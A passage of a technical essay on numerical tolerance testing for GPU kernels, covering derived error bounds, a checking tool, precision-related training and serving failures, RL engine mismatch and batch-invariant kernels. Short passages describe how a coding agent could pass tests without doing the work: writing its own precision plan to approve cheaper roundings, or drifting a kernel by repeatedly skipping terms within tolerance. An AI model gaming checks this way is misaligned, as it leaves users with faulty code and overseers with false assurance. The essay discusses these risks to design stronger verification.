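with probability at least 1 − 2n·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). The number λ sets the safety margin.

For a dot product of length 4,096, the two bounds depend on the format of the running total:

| Running total | nu | Worst-case bound γₙ | √n·u |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| fp16 | 2 | none | 0.03 |
| bf16 | 16 | none | 0.25 |

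With an fp32 total and λ = 6, the probabilistic bound is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the worst-case bound, and it has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of failing. Ipsen and Zhou's *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives a similar bound that is tighter than the worst-case bound once the length n exceeds 80, even with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

The worst-case bound does not exist for a bf16 total, because nu is above 1. At λ = 6, the probabilistic bound allows an error almost four times as large as Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, so a kernel that returned zero would satisfy it.

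Real kernels often have smaller errors than either bound because they add in blocks. Higham's *Can We Solve Linear Algebra Problems at Extreme Scale and Low Precisions* (2021) explains the effect. If a kernel splits 4,096 products into 64 blocks of 64, adds up each block and then adds the 64 results, each product goes through at most about 128 roundings. In fp32, this lowers the worst-case bound from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. But a test that must accept any reduction order cannot use the smaller bound.

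Higham and Mary tested their bound on dot products of random numbers between 0 and 1. It held with λ = 1 in all but one of the fp32 runs, although the theory requires a λ of about 6. In fp16, the worst-case bound could not guarantee a single correct digit for vectors longer than 1,000, while the actual error was about 1%.

They also found that the assumption fails in two situations. In a very long sum of positive numbers, the total becomes so large that many additions no longer change it, and the errors all point the same way. In fp32 this began at around a million terms. If all the terms are equal, the same rounding error repeats many times and never averages out.

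The matrix-vector kernel that KernelBench rejected is close to the first of these situations. Its worst error, 53.5, was about twice what KernelBench allowed. For a sum of 2²⁰ products, the worst-case bound allows 17,500, and the probabilistic bound with λ = 6 allows 96. Both bounds would accept the kernel if its specification permits a plain fp32 sum. But its outputs were too low on average, so the zero-average assumption was already failing.

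### From a precision plan to a verdict

A kernel contains more than dot products, so numoracle has to track errors through a sequence of operations. The tester first writes the reference with a number format attached to each step, which Shi calls the precision plan. For Liger's RMSNorm, the steps are to square and add the entries in fp32, take the reciprocal square root in fp32, store the normalized row in bf16, multiply it by a learned weight in fp32 and store the result in bf16. The plan also includes the accuracy of the GPU's division and square root functions.

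The plan fixes where a correct kernel may round but leaves open the reduction order, the tile sizes and whether the hardware fuses a multiplication with the addition that follows. Every kernel that follows the plan counts as correct, and Shi's "legal set" contains all the outputs that such kernels could return for a given input. If a kernel saves memory by storing partial sums in bf16, it rounds in extra places and counts as incorrect unless the tester adds those roundings to the plan.

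This matters for AI-written code because lowering the precision of an intermediate result is an easy way to make a kernel faster. The plan specifies which of these reductions an agent may make. If the agent writes the plan as well as the kernel, it can approve its own reductions.

numoracle then runs the reference in fp64 on the same input as the kernel. Next to each value v, it stores a summary of the error that a correct kernel could have at that point. Every operation updates the summary:

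- Rounding to a format adds an error of up to about u·|v|.
- Adding two values combines their errors.
- Applying a function multiplies the error by the function's slope, then adds the inaccuracy of the GPU's version of that function. The slope of 1/√x is steep near zero, so the limit grows automatically for rows of tiny numbers.

At the end, the limit for each output is

B = D + min(W, λR), with λ = √(2 ln(8N/δ)).

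Here D bounds the errors that the tool does not treat as random, such as those of math functions. W is the worst-case total of the other rounding errors, and R is their probabilistic scale, which plays the role of √n·u. N is the number of outputs, and δ is the acceptable chance of rejecting a correct kernel, which Shi sets to one in a million. The limit grows slowly with the number of outputs, since λ is 7.3 for 37,000 outputs and 7.7 for a million.

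The tool also tracks errors that several values share. Suppose a kernel rounds 1 + 3·2⁻⁹ to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds the results. The single rounding error of 2⁻⁹ enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. If numoracle treated these as 4,096 independent errors, it would allow an error of only 1.42 and always reject this correct kernel. Because it records that they come from one rounding, it allows 17.1.

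numoracle compares the kernel's output o with v in two ways. It checks that |o − v| ≤ B, and it also checks the final rounding. If v⁻ is the exact value before the final store and B⁻ is the error limit at that point, a correct output must lie between the rounded value of v⁻ − B⁻ and the rounded value of v⁻ + B⁻.

For example, suppose v⁻ is 1.905, B⁻ is 0.0001 and the kernel stores its result in bf16. The neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1.8984 and 1.9063, and every value within 0.0001 of 1.905 rounds to 1.9063. A faulty kernel that cuts off the extra digits instead of rounding returns 1.8984. Its error is 0.0066, within the ordinary limit of about 0.0075, so only the check on the final rounding rejects it.

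That check rejects at least about a quarter of truncated outputs if B⁻ is small and the values are spread evenly between neighbouring bf16 numbers. A faulty store that affects many outputs is therefore very unlikely to pass undetected.

### What the one-in-a-million guarantee assumes

Shi proves that numoracle rejects a correct kernel with a probability of at most δ per call. The proof is in ordinary mathematical prose, without the machine checking that some other work on floating-point errors uses, and it depends on four assumptions:

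- **Rounding errors average to zero**, whatever errors came before them. Connolly, Higham and Mary (2021), in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, prove this for stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. GPU kernels normally round to the nearest number, so for them it is an idealization.
- **The hardware is as accurate as numoracle's profile of it.** Before a test on a new GPU, the tool tries each math function on about four million inputs and measures how the matrix units add. On both of the GPUs in the study, the matrix units truncated their sums, which biases them toward zero, so numoracle counts that error in D. A deliberately difficult test on an A100 GPU still exceeded an earlier version of the profile by a factor of nearly two, and Shi had to widen it.
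- **Every value stays finite** and within the range where each function is defined. If numoracle cannot establish this, it reports the result as inconclusive.
- **fp64 is precise enough to calculate the limits.** Shi compared a sample of them with 100-digit arithmetic.

The probability describes a mathematical model of rounding. A real kernel with a fixed reduction order makes the same errors each time it runs on the same input, so numoracle either always rejects it on that input or never does.

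A tester who doubts the zero-average assumption can switch it off, and numoracle then uses the worst-case limit D + W. In the study, this reduced the share of faulty runs it caught by only 3.7 percentage points for kernels from Liger and 4.6 for those from Unsloth, a library for fine-tuning language models. The final rounding to 16 bits accounts for most of the limit in most of these kernels, so earlier errors have little effect. They matter more for matrix multiplications in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, where the limits became 2.2 to 2.8 times wider.

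### Faults caught and correct kernels rejected

Shi tested numoracle on 13 Triton operators from Liger, Unsloth and vLLM, in bf16, fp16 and fp32. Mutation rules inserted single faults, such as an extra rounding, a truncating store or a mask shifted by one position. Of the resulting mutants, 124 changed the output. A check counts as catching a mutant only if it rejects the mutant and accepts the correct kernel on the same input. The comparison includes a formula, proposed for AMD's aiter library, that increases the tolerance with the unit roundoff, the length of the sum and the largest output.

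| Check | Mutants caught, of 124 | Correct runs rejected | Correct runs rejected, rows near zero or constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0% | 0% |
| aiter formula | 83 | 17.9% | 0% |
| Each library's own tolerances | 77 | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| atol = rtol = 10⁻² | 76 | 5.8% | 23.9% |
| PyTorch defaults | 59 | 33.6% | 46.7% |

PyTorch's defaults came last partly because they rejected every run of the correct vLLM kernels, so they got no credit for any vLLM mutant. numoracle also accepted all 30,000 runs of harmless variants, such as those with different block sizes. These results held on both GPUs.

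A developer with time to tune the tolerances can do better than these fixed settings, and Shi tried 400 ways of tuning them. Tuned tolerances that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of Liger inputs caught at most 31 of Liger's 53 mutants, while numoracle caught 50. One tolerance, chosen with full knowledge of the mutants and test inputs, caught 52 with no false alarms, but it rejected 70% of correct runs on rows that were near zero or constant. The main advantage of a calculated limit is therefore that it adjusts when the inputs change.

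numoracle does less well in fp32. It rejected 85% of the bf16 runs of Liger mutants but only 43% of the fp32 runs, about the same as PyTorch's defaults. fp32 rounding errors are tiny, and the allowance for inaccurate math functions is much larger than they are. Inputs with extreme values caused a different problem. On 634 of about 17,000 runs with unusual inputs, the tool could not rule out an overflow in fp16 and returned no verdict.

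Shi also tested numoracle on real bugs by replaying nine past code changes from the three libraries. It detected the fault in eight of them and rejected none of the corrected versions. In one, a Liger kernel kept an intermediate matrix product in low precision, which numoracle caught on 128 of 200 inputs. A tolerance tuned on ordinary random inputs against PyTorch caught it on one input and rejected the corrected kernel 101 times.

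In the ninth change, a Liger developer had added a rounding step so that the kernel would match the implementation in Hugging Face's popular model library. The old kernel was more accurate, so numoracle accepted it. Someone who needs a rewrite to reproduce an existing model's behaviour might still want to reject the old kernel. numoracle has a mode for this that treats chosen rounding steps as part of the reference, but that mode's error limits were too wide to detect the change.

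Running the check takes 5 to 14 milliseconds on the faster GPU, about 80 times as long as the kernel, which is acceptable for a test. Writing the plans takes more care. Most Liger references are 10 to 29 lines long, while the Mamba2 reference is 145 lines, including its helper functions. During development, one plan listed a bf16 multiplication as fp32, and numoracle rejected correct kernels until Shi corrected it. A plan that is too permissive is more dangerous because it silently accepts faulty kernels.

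### Faults that no tolerance can reveal

If a faulty kernel returns an output that some correct kernel could also have returned on that input, any check that accepts every legal output must accept it. A better error analysis can tighten the error limit toward the set of legal outputs, but it cannot distinguish two kernels whose outputs are both in that set.

Three of the eight mutants that numoracle missed misplace ε, the small constant that RMSNorm and LayerNorm add inside the square root to prevent division by zero. For a row whose mean square is about 1, this mistake changes the result by about one part in a million, far less than the rounding error of bf16. For a row whose mean square is close to ε, it changes the result by orders of magnitude, and numoracle caught it every time on such rows. Adding them to the test inputs fixed the problem, whereas a tighter tolerance would only have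 rejected correct kernels.

Checking more of the output can also help. Two faults in a loss function changed the losses of individual rows, but the test compared only their average. numoracle detected both once the kernel returned a loss for each row.

Shi found that correct kernels are biased, so their rounding errors don't simply average out over many runs. One correct Unsloth kernel deviated from the fp64 value in the same direction on every run. A test that pools runs to expose a small, repeated fault would first need a limit on how biased a correct kernel may be.

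### Measuring the error instead of deriving it

A tester can avoid the mathematics by running a kernel known to be correct and recording the size of its errors. Sarkar (2026) did this for 26 Triton kernels in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*. For each operation and number format, Sarkar took the largest error from each test of the correct kernel and set the new atol to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors.

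Most of the new tolerances were smaller than the old ones, typically by a factor of 100 to 200. For attention in fp16, the tolerance fell from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. The test caught 82.4% of faulty runs, up from 73.2%, but it also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, up from none. The largest gain came from a softmax kernel that mishandled the end of each row. In fp16, the test rejected 66% of that kernel's runs, up from 28%.

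The false-alarm rate of about 1% is probably too optimistic, because Sarkar measured it on the same runs that set the tolerances. Shi tried the same rule on Liger, Unsloth and vLLM. It rejected 2% to 5% of correct runs when the tolerances were set and tested on the same inputs, and 31% to 41% when they were set on ordinary random inputs of one shape and applied to other inputs. In the second case, it rejected at least 90% of correct runs on rows near zero or constant. Shi's second test is harsher than Sarkar's, whose calibration inputs were more varied, but a rewritten kernel will also run on inputs that weren't used for calibration.

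A measured tolerance also depends on the kernel used to measure it. Sarkar used only one GPU model, the RTX 3060. An equally correct kernel may have larger errors on another GPU or with a different reduction order. The method also needs a correct kernel for the same operation, which may not exist if an agent has just fused several operations in a new way.

Measurement works better when the code stays the same and only the hardware changes. In *TAO* (2025), Yao, Su and colleagues wanted to check whether a cloud provider had really run the model a customer paid for. They ran each model on 50 inputs and several kinds of GPU, recorded the largest differences for every operation and multiplied them by three to set thresholds. For language models, these thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than theoretical bounds. The thresholds raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs.

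### Drift over many rewrites

Agreement within a tolerance is not transitive, so even a well-chosen tolerance gives little protection if an agent compares each rewrite only with the previous one. If every version stays within ε of its predecessor, version k can be as far as kε from the original.

Suppose a kernel adds up positive numbers, and an agent finds it can skip a few terms that contribute 0.5% of the total. The new kernel is slightly faster and passes a test with a 1% tolerance. If the agent does this 100 times, each time comparing the result with the last accepted version, every test passes, but the final kernel returns only about 61% of the correct sum. Rounding errors alone would rarely build up like this because they tend to differ in sign, but an agent searching for speed keeps selecting changes that leave out work.

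numoracle prevents this drift by design, because it centres its limit on the fp64 value of the original reference. Two kernels that it accepts can differ from each other by up to 2B, but the hundredth rewrite has no more room for error than the first.

When an agent replaces many kernels, errors can also build up across the model even if each kernel passes its own test. Yao and colleagues looked for this buildup in three models and found that ordinary differences between GPUs did not grow from the early operations to the late ones, apart from a few spikes. They then simulated an attacker who tries to change the model's final answer by making small shifts in the output of every operation, always within the allowed error. When worst-case theoretical limits set the allowed error, the attack succeeded on 12.6% of the easiest targets for the language model Qwen3-8B and 58.6% for the older text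 model BERT-large. Probabilistic limits cut these rates to 2.4% and zero, respectively. With thresholds measured on real hardware, the attack never succeeded.

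## Small numerical differences that broke training or serving

A tolerance test compares the outputs of a single kernel call, but training calls the same kernels over many thousands of steps, and each step changes the weights that later calls use. A served model generates tokens one at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next. An error that looks harmless in one call can build up over many calls or make the model pick the wrong token. Researchers and engineers have documented such failures in pretraining, serving and reinforcement learning.

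### What training normally tolerates

Most models train successfully despite a lot of rounding error. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) describes bf16 as the default 16-bit format for large-scale training, and lists PaLM, Chinchilla and Meta's LLaMA models among the format's successes. Training usually does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keeps a master copy of the weights in fp32, so that small updates don't disappear in rounding.

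Some developers train in FP8, a family of 8-bit formats with only two or three fraction bits. One FP8 system that Qiu and Yao cite used 39% less memory than bf16 training and ran 75% faster. Such systems need extra safeguards, mainly scaling factors that keep each tensor within the format's narrow range. Training can also diverge in bf16. In another study that Qiu and Yao cite, about 10% of GPT-2 training runs diverged in pure bf16, while none did in TF32.

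Trained models also work well at low precision. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on two sets of competition mathematics problems. With up to 32,000 tokens per question, it scored 62.4% in bf16, 63.1% in fp16 and 62.4% in fp32 on one set, and 29.9%, 30.9% and 28.4% respectively on the other.

### A rounding error that leaned one way

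For more than two years, people training small GPT-2 models with FlashAttention in bf16 had reported that the loss suddenly exploded after several thousand steps of normal training. Using standard attention or fp32 prevented this but made training less efficient.

Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in a 12-layer GPT-2 model. They recorded the exact sequence of training data from a failed run and replayed it, changing one part of the computation at a time:

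| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No tiling: each attention matrix computed in one piece | diverged |
| FlashAttention in layer 2 only | diverged |
| Standard attention in layer 2, FlashAttention elsewhere | stable |
| Attention output in fp32 for six attention heads | stable |
| Only the product of attention weights and values in fp32 | stable |

Rounding the attention output in one layer caused the problem. Turning off tiling, which changes the order of the sums, did not affect the outcome.

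FlashAttention uses that output again in the backward pass. For each token, it multiplies the output O, entry by entry, by the gradient of the loss with respect to O, and adds up the products to get a number δ. Any error in δ carries over to the gradient of the weights that produce the attention queries. If e_T is the error in δ for token T, the size of the gradient's error is that of

α · Σ_T e_T · M_T,

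where α is a fixed scaling factor and M_T is a matrix that depends on the token.

This sum grew in the failing run because the matrices M_T had nearly the same structure across tokens and training steps, and the errors e_T added up to a positive total over the 100 steps that Qiu and Yao tracked before the failure. The sum stays small if the errors have random signs or the matrices have little in common. Here, each update pushed the weights a little further in the same direction, until the weights and activations became abnormally large and the loss exploded.

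A small bias can do more damage than a larger random error. Over 10,000 steps, independent errors of typical size 1 with random signs add up to about 100, while a constant error of 0.1 adds up to 1,000.

Rounding to the nearest number favoured one direction here, though it should not. FlashAttention subtracts the largest score in each row, so that score always gets a weight of e⁰ = 1. If two scores tie for the maximum, the output contains the plain sum of two entries from the value matrix. In the feature that Qiu and Yao examined, most of those entries were negative.

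Suppose both entries lie between −2 and −4, where bf16 numbers are 1/64 apart. Their sum is then a multiple of 1/64, but it lies between −4 and −8, where bf16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so about half of all such sums fall exactly halfway between two bf16 numbers. The standard rule rounds halfway cases up about as often as down. But the row's other tokens add small amounts that are also mostly negative, which push the sum just past halfway, so it rounds to the more negative number.

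In Qiu and Yao's example, the sum was −4.70399, just past the halfway point of −4.703125, so it was stored as −4.71875. Sums that start on a bf16 number are shifted by the same small amount and round back, which causes a much smaller error in the opposite direction. On average, the output is therefore too negative. The gradient for the same features was also mostly negative, so its product with the output error made e_T positive.

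The hardware rounded that sum correctly. The error of 0.0148 is about a fifth of what PyTorch's default rtol for bf16 allows, and it would also have to fall within a derived limit such as numoracle's. To find the bias, a test would have to average signed errors over many calls and use realistic inputs. Random scores rarely tie for the maximum, and random values are positive as often as negative, so the errors would cancel. Qiu and Yao also found that ties became more common before the loss exploded, so inputs recorded early in training might not reveal the problem.

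The fix changes the number that the softmax subtracts. When a row has more than one maximum, it subtracts a multiple of that maximum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. Every exponential is then below 1, and the products no longer fall on halfway points. Subtracting a slightly larger fixed constant in every row would not work, because the weights themselves would round consistently in one direction.

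With this change, the GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without diverging, under two optimizers, and a larger GPT-2 model trained for 100,000 steps without diverging. These long runs are better evidence than the replayed run, because almost any disturbance might have prevented the failure in the replay.

The old and new versions are the same function over the reals, so an equivalence proof that ignores rounding cannot distinguish the version that diverged from the one that trained. Such a proof also cannot distinguish between two algebraically equal formulas for δ, although switching from the first to the second also stabilized training.

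The analysis covers one failure in one family of small models. Qiu and Yao also saw tied maxima and similar matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, but they do not claim that that model would diverge.

### Claude's missing tokens

A served model can go wrong without errors building up gradually. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three bugs. One was a routing error, unrelated to arithmetic, that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another was in how Claude picked tokens on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anthropic did not say what share of requests that bug affected.

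A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next and then draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, Claude considers only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability that is typically 0.99 or 0.999. At temperature zero, which removes the randomness, it should always pick the most likely token.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token at this setting. The model computed its probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32. Google's XLA compiler may by default convert some operations to fp32 to save time, so operations that should have agreed on which token was most likely ran at different precisions.

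Suppose one step computes the maximum token probability in fp32 as 0.3345, while another stores the same token's probability in bf16 as 0.3340. A filter that keeps only tokens at or above the maximum will discard that token, which holds a third of the total probability, so computing the maximum more accurately makes the program's output worse. Many tolerance tests would accept the 0.0005 difference that caused this.

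The engineers added a workaround for the precision problem. In August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to fix the problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The code used an approximate top-k operation to find the most likely tokens quickly. The approximation should have caused errors only among the least likely tokens it returned, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

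This was a compiler bug, not a rounding error, so an ordinary test could in principle have caught it. But it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic noted that the same code gave correct results on a CPU.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules kept engineers from examining many of the conversations that had gone wrong. It rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12. It then switched to an exact top-k and moved more of the calculation to fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

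A whole-model benchmark is thus a weak check on a single operation. A direct test that the top-k result includes the most likely token would be much more sensitive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes software developer Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests. Hearn noted that the test code Anthropic published for the compiler bug only printed its outputs, and that the planned remedies relied on more evaluations.

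Roune, who led software development for the third generation of TPUs at Google, also thinks that approximate top-k had too little testing. In *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers*, he calls intermittent wrong results the worst kind of bug. On an earlier compiler project, he wrote a fuzzer that made existing tests more complicated without changing the correct answer, turning each test into about 20. That approach suits bugs that depend on neighbouring operations, which testing an operation alone would miss.

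### Two engines with the same weights

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many responses, a scoring program rates them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Most systems use a sampling engine such as vLLM to write the responses quickly and a separate training engine such as PyTorch's FSDP to compute the updates. Both engines load the same weights, but they use different kernels and reduction orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

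Call the sampling engine's probability for a whole response μ(y) and the training engine's π(y). If R(y) is the score, the update should follow the average of

R(y) · ∇ log π(y)

over responses drawn from π. The sampling engine draws them from μ instead, so the average is biased. Researchers call this off-policy training, because the responses come from a different distribution than the one the update assumes.

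The gap grows with the length of the response because log π(y) − log μ(y) is the sum of the per-token differences δ_t (unrelated to FlashAttention's δ). If these differences average −0.001 over 10,000 tokens, they add up to −10, and the training engine assigns the response a probability about 22,000 times lower than the sampling engine did.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows that the differences vary widely from token to token. In one sentence written by Qwen3-8B, the sampling and training engines gave most tokens almost identical probabilities. But after "The problem states", the sampling engine's top choice was "that", while the training engine's was a colon and a line break. In a run with a smaller model, the average difference was small, but some tokens had a δ_t near 1, so their probabilities differed by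 a factor of almost three.

Mixture-of-experts models add another discrete choice, because a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A small numerical difference can change which experts run (*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One remedy is to record which experts the sampling engine chose and reuse those choices during training (*FP8-RL*, 2026).

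The zero-mismatch study tested whether the numerical gap between the sampling and training engines can ruin training on its own. It introduced VeXact, a sampling engine that matches the training engine bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM in training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both runs used a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch of responses. The vLLM run improved at first but deteriorated after step 280, with its training reward falling from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on a separate mathematics test from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.753 and a test score of 0.534.

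They also tested GRPO, a popular algorithm that makes several updates per batch and compares each token's current probability with the one it had when the response was written. With VeXact, a 1.7-billion-parameter model held a training reward of about 0.93. With vLLM, the result depended on which engine supplied the earlier probability:

- When the training engine recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665.
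- When the sampling engine supplied it, the reward fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse completely.

In the run that recomputed probabilities, the standard measures of how far the model had moved from its earlier version looked normal for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. The researchers found the distortion only when they separated the tokens the algorithm was meant to make more likely from those it was meant to make less likely. The mismatch shifted the two groups by different amounts, which was not visible in the overall averages.

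Both engines' kernels could pass a test against the same fp64 reference, because such a test doesn't compare the engines with each other. An agent that speeds up only the sampling engine could therefore destabilize training. A more relevant check would run both engines on the same sampled responses, compare log-probabilities token by token, and report the largest differences as well as the average.

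### fp16 against bf16

Researchers first tried to correct the mismatch in the algorithm. Multiplying each response's contribution by π(y)/μ(y) removes the bias in theory, but for long responses a few very large ratios can dominate the update. Some methods therefore cap the ratio, and others discard responses whose ratio exceeds a limit. Qi and colleagues estimate that common implementations add about 25% to training compute. These methods also leave a mismatch at deployment, because the weights are optimized for the training engine but users get answers from the inference engine.

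Qi and colleagues proposed switching both engines from bf16 to fp16, whose three extra fraction bits make rounding errors eight times smaller. In their measurements, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in fp16. Because fp16 has a narrower range, small gradients can round to zero. To prevent this, training software multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by the same factor before the update.

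They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems, each of which it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach nearly 100% on such a set. In bf16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping a separate ratio for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. Discarding whole responses with large ratios kept training stable and reached 95%, though slowly. In fp16, a basic algorithm with the exact π(y)/μ(y) correction reached 99%.

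The pattern held for a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model from another family, whose bf16 run became unstable after about 150 steps. Training in bf16 but sampling in fp32 also prevented collapse, though sampling took nearly three times as long. This supports rounding as the cause, since the training engine's arithmetic had not changed.

Work published in 2026 suggests that fp16 is one of several remedies. The zero-mismatch study found a combination of existing corrections that closely tracked its bit-for-bit baseline. *FP8-RL* presents an even lower-precision system as practical and stable. Qi and colleagues themselves warned that fp16's limited range could cause problems in extremely large models.

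*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues from its experiments that the training-inference mismatch changes during training rather than being fixed background noise. Smaller updates suppress it, so the paper proposes halving the learning rate at regular intervals. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the mismatch into a roughly constant part, which comes from the engines' arithmetic, and a part that changes as training updates the weights. Which correction works depends on which part is causing the problem.

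Testing the kernels alone therefore cannot determine how much disagreement between the engines is safe, because that also depends on the learning rate and the correction method. An engineer can change either one after the kernels have passed.

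## Batch-invariant kernels: making runs repeat bit for bit

Making two engines return identical bits is one way to stop their results from differing, but a single engine often returns different bits from one run to the next. Even at temperature zero, where the same prompt should always get the same answer, the answer often changes. The same problem affects anyone comparing a rewritten kernel with a reference that returns different bits each time it runs.

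### Why the same input gives different bits

Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, and several things can change that order. Some kernels use atomic additions, which let many threads add to the same memory location without losing any contribution. The hardware does not fix the order of these additions, so the sum can depend on which thread finishes first. Batch size can also change the order. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and a kernel may split its sums differently for 4 requests than for 40. A different GPU model or library version may also use a different kernel.

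Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that thread timing, which many people blamed for the changing answers, is an incomplete explanation. In its simple test, a GPU multiplies the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times and returns the same bits every time, although thousands of threads run at once.

The forward pass, which computes a language model's predictions, usually contains no atomic additions. Most batches have enough rows for each GPU core to add up whole rows. When a batch has too few, kernels can split a sum into parts and combine them in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. The forward pass therefore returns the same bits whenever it receives exactly the same batch.

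Users don't control the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main reason that answers vary. Batch size can also affect answers on CPUs and TPUs.

In one demonstration, a single row was multiplied by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a 2,048-row batch. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, which is small relative to the terms being added. The example uses large numbers of both signs, so the products in each sum mostly cancel, but their absolute values add up to about two billion. The difference is less than a millionth of that total.

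Thread timing matters more in training, where FlashAttention's backward pass commonly uses atomic additions to accumulate gradients. According to *DASH* (2026), switching to a deterministic version can lower throughput by up to 37.9%, because threads must wait their turn to add. *DASH* reorders the work to shorten these waits, which makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster.

### Fixing the order for every batch size

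A kernel is batch-invariant if each row of its output has the same bits whatever the batch size. In PyTorch, operations that handle each number separately already have this property. Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three operations in the forward pass that sum numbers: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. The usual kernel gives each row to one core, which adds up the squares of the row's entries. A very small batch leaves most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each row among several cores, which changes the reduction order. A batch-invariant kernel can leave those cores idle, since a small batch finishes quickly anyway. It can also split every row the same way at all batch sizes, which is somewhat slower for large batches.

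A matrix multiplication kernel normally gives each core one tile of the output. A 1,024 × 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of size 128 × 128, too few to occupy a large GPU. In such cases, fast kernels divide the summed dimension among several cores (split-K). They may also use a different matrix instruction for small batches, and each instruction can have its own internal order of addition. A batch-invariant kernel keeps the order fixed by using one compiled configuration, with one tile size and one instruction, for every shape. This gave about 20% lower performance than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library.

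Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because it also sums over earlier tokens. The server stores the keys and values for those tokens in a cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and there are 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four, so the grouping of the sum changes. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before computing attention removes this difference.

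When the model generates one token at a time, attention also needs to split its long sum over many cores. The usual kernel divides the tokens evenly into as many parts as it needs, for example 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250, so the boundaries move with the workload. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part, giving three parts of 256 and one of 232. The second part then always starts at token 257, however many tokens the server processes together.

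### One prompt, 80 answers

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

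They measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. Generating 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after they improved the attention kernel. They had made little effort to optimize the new kernels.

They also made a sampling engine and a training engine match bit for bit in a reinforcement learning run, and training stayed stable. Training with mismatched engines and no correction collapsed, as in the failures described earlier. A run with mismatched engines and a standard correction for the difference also stayed stable, so exact agreement was sufficient in this experiment but not necessary.

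### Deterministic modes in serving and training software

The two main open-source serving engines soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang built on batch-invariant kernels. vLLM has a similar mode, which users turn on with a single setting. Its *batch invariance* documentation page lists support for recent NVIDIA GPUs, AMD's Instinct GPUs and some Intel hardware.

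These modes can slow down a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates tokens with the ordinary kernels, checks them with a fixed reduction order and rolls back any that fail.

*CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable results from ordinary kernels more simply, by having the server pad every batch with dummy rows to a fixed size. At a fixed batch size, many kernels add up each row's values in the same order wherever the row sits in the batch, so a request gets the same bits no matter which other requests are in the batch. This doesn't work with every kernel. Thinking Machines Lab notes that stream-K kernels divide the sum differently for different output tiles, so a row's result also depends on its position.

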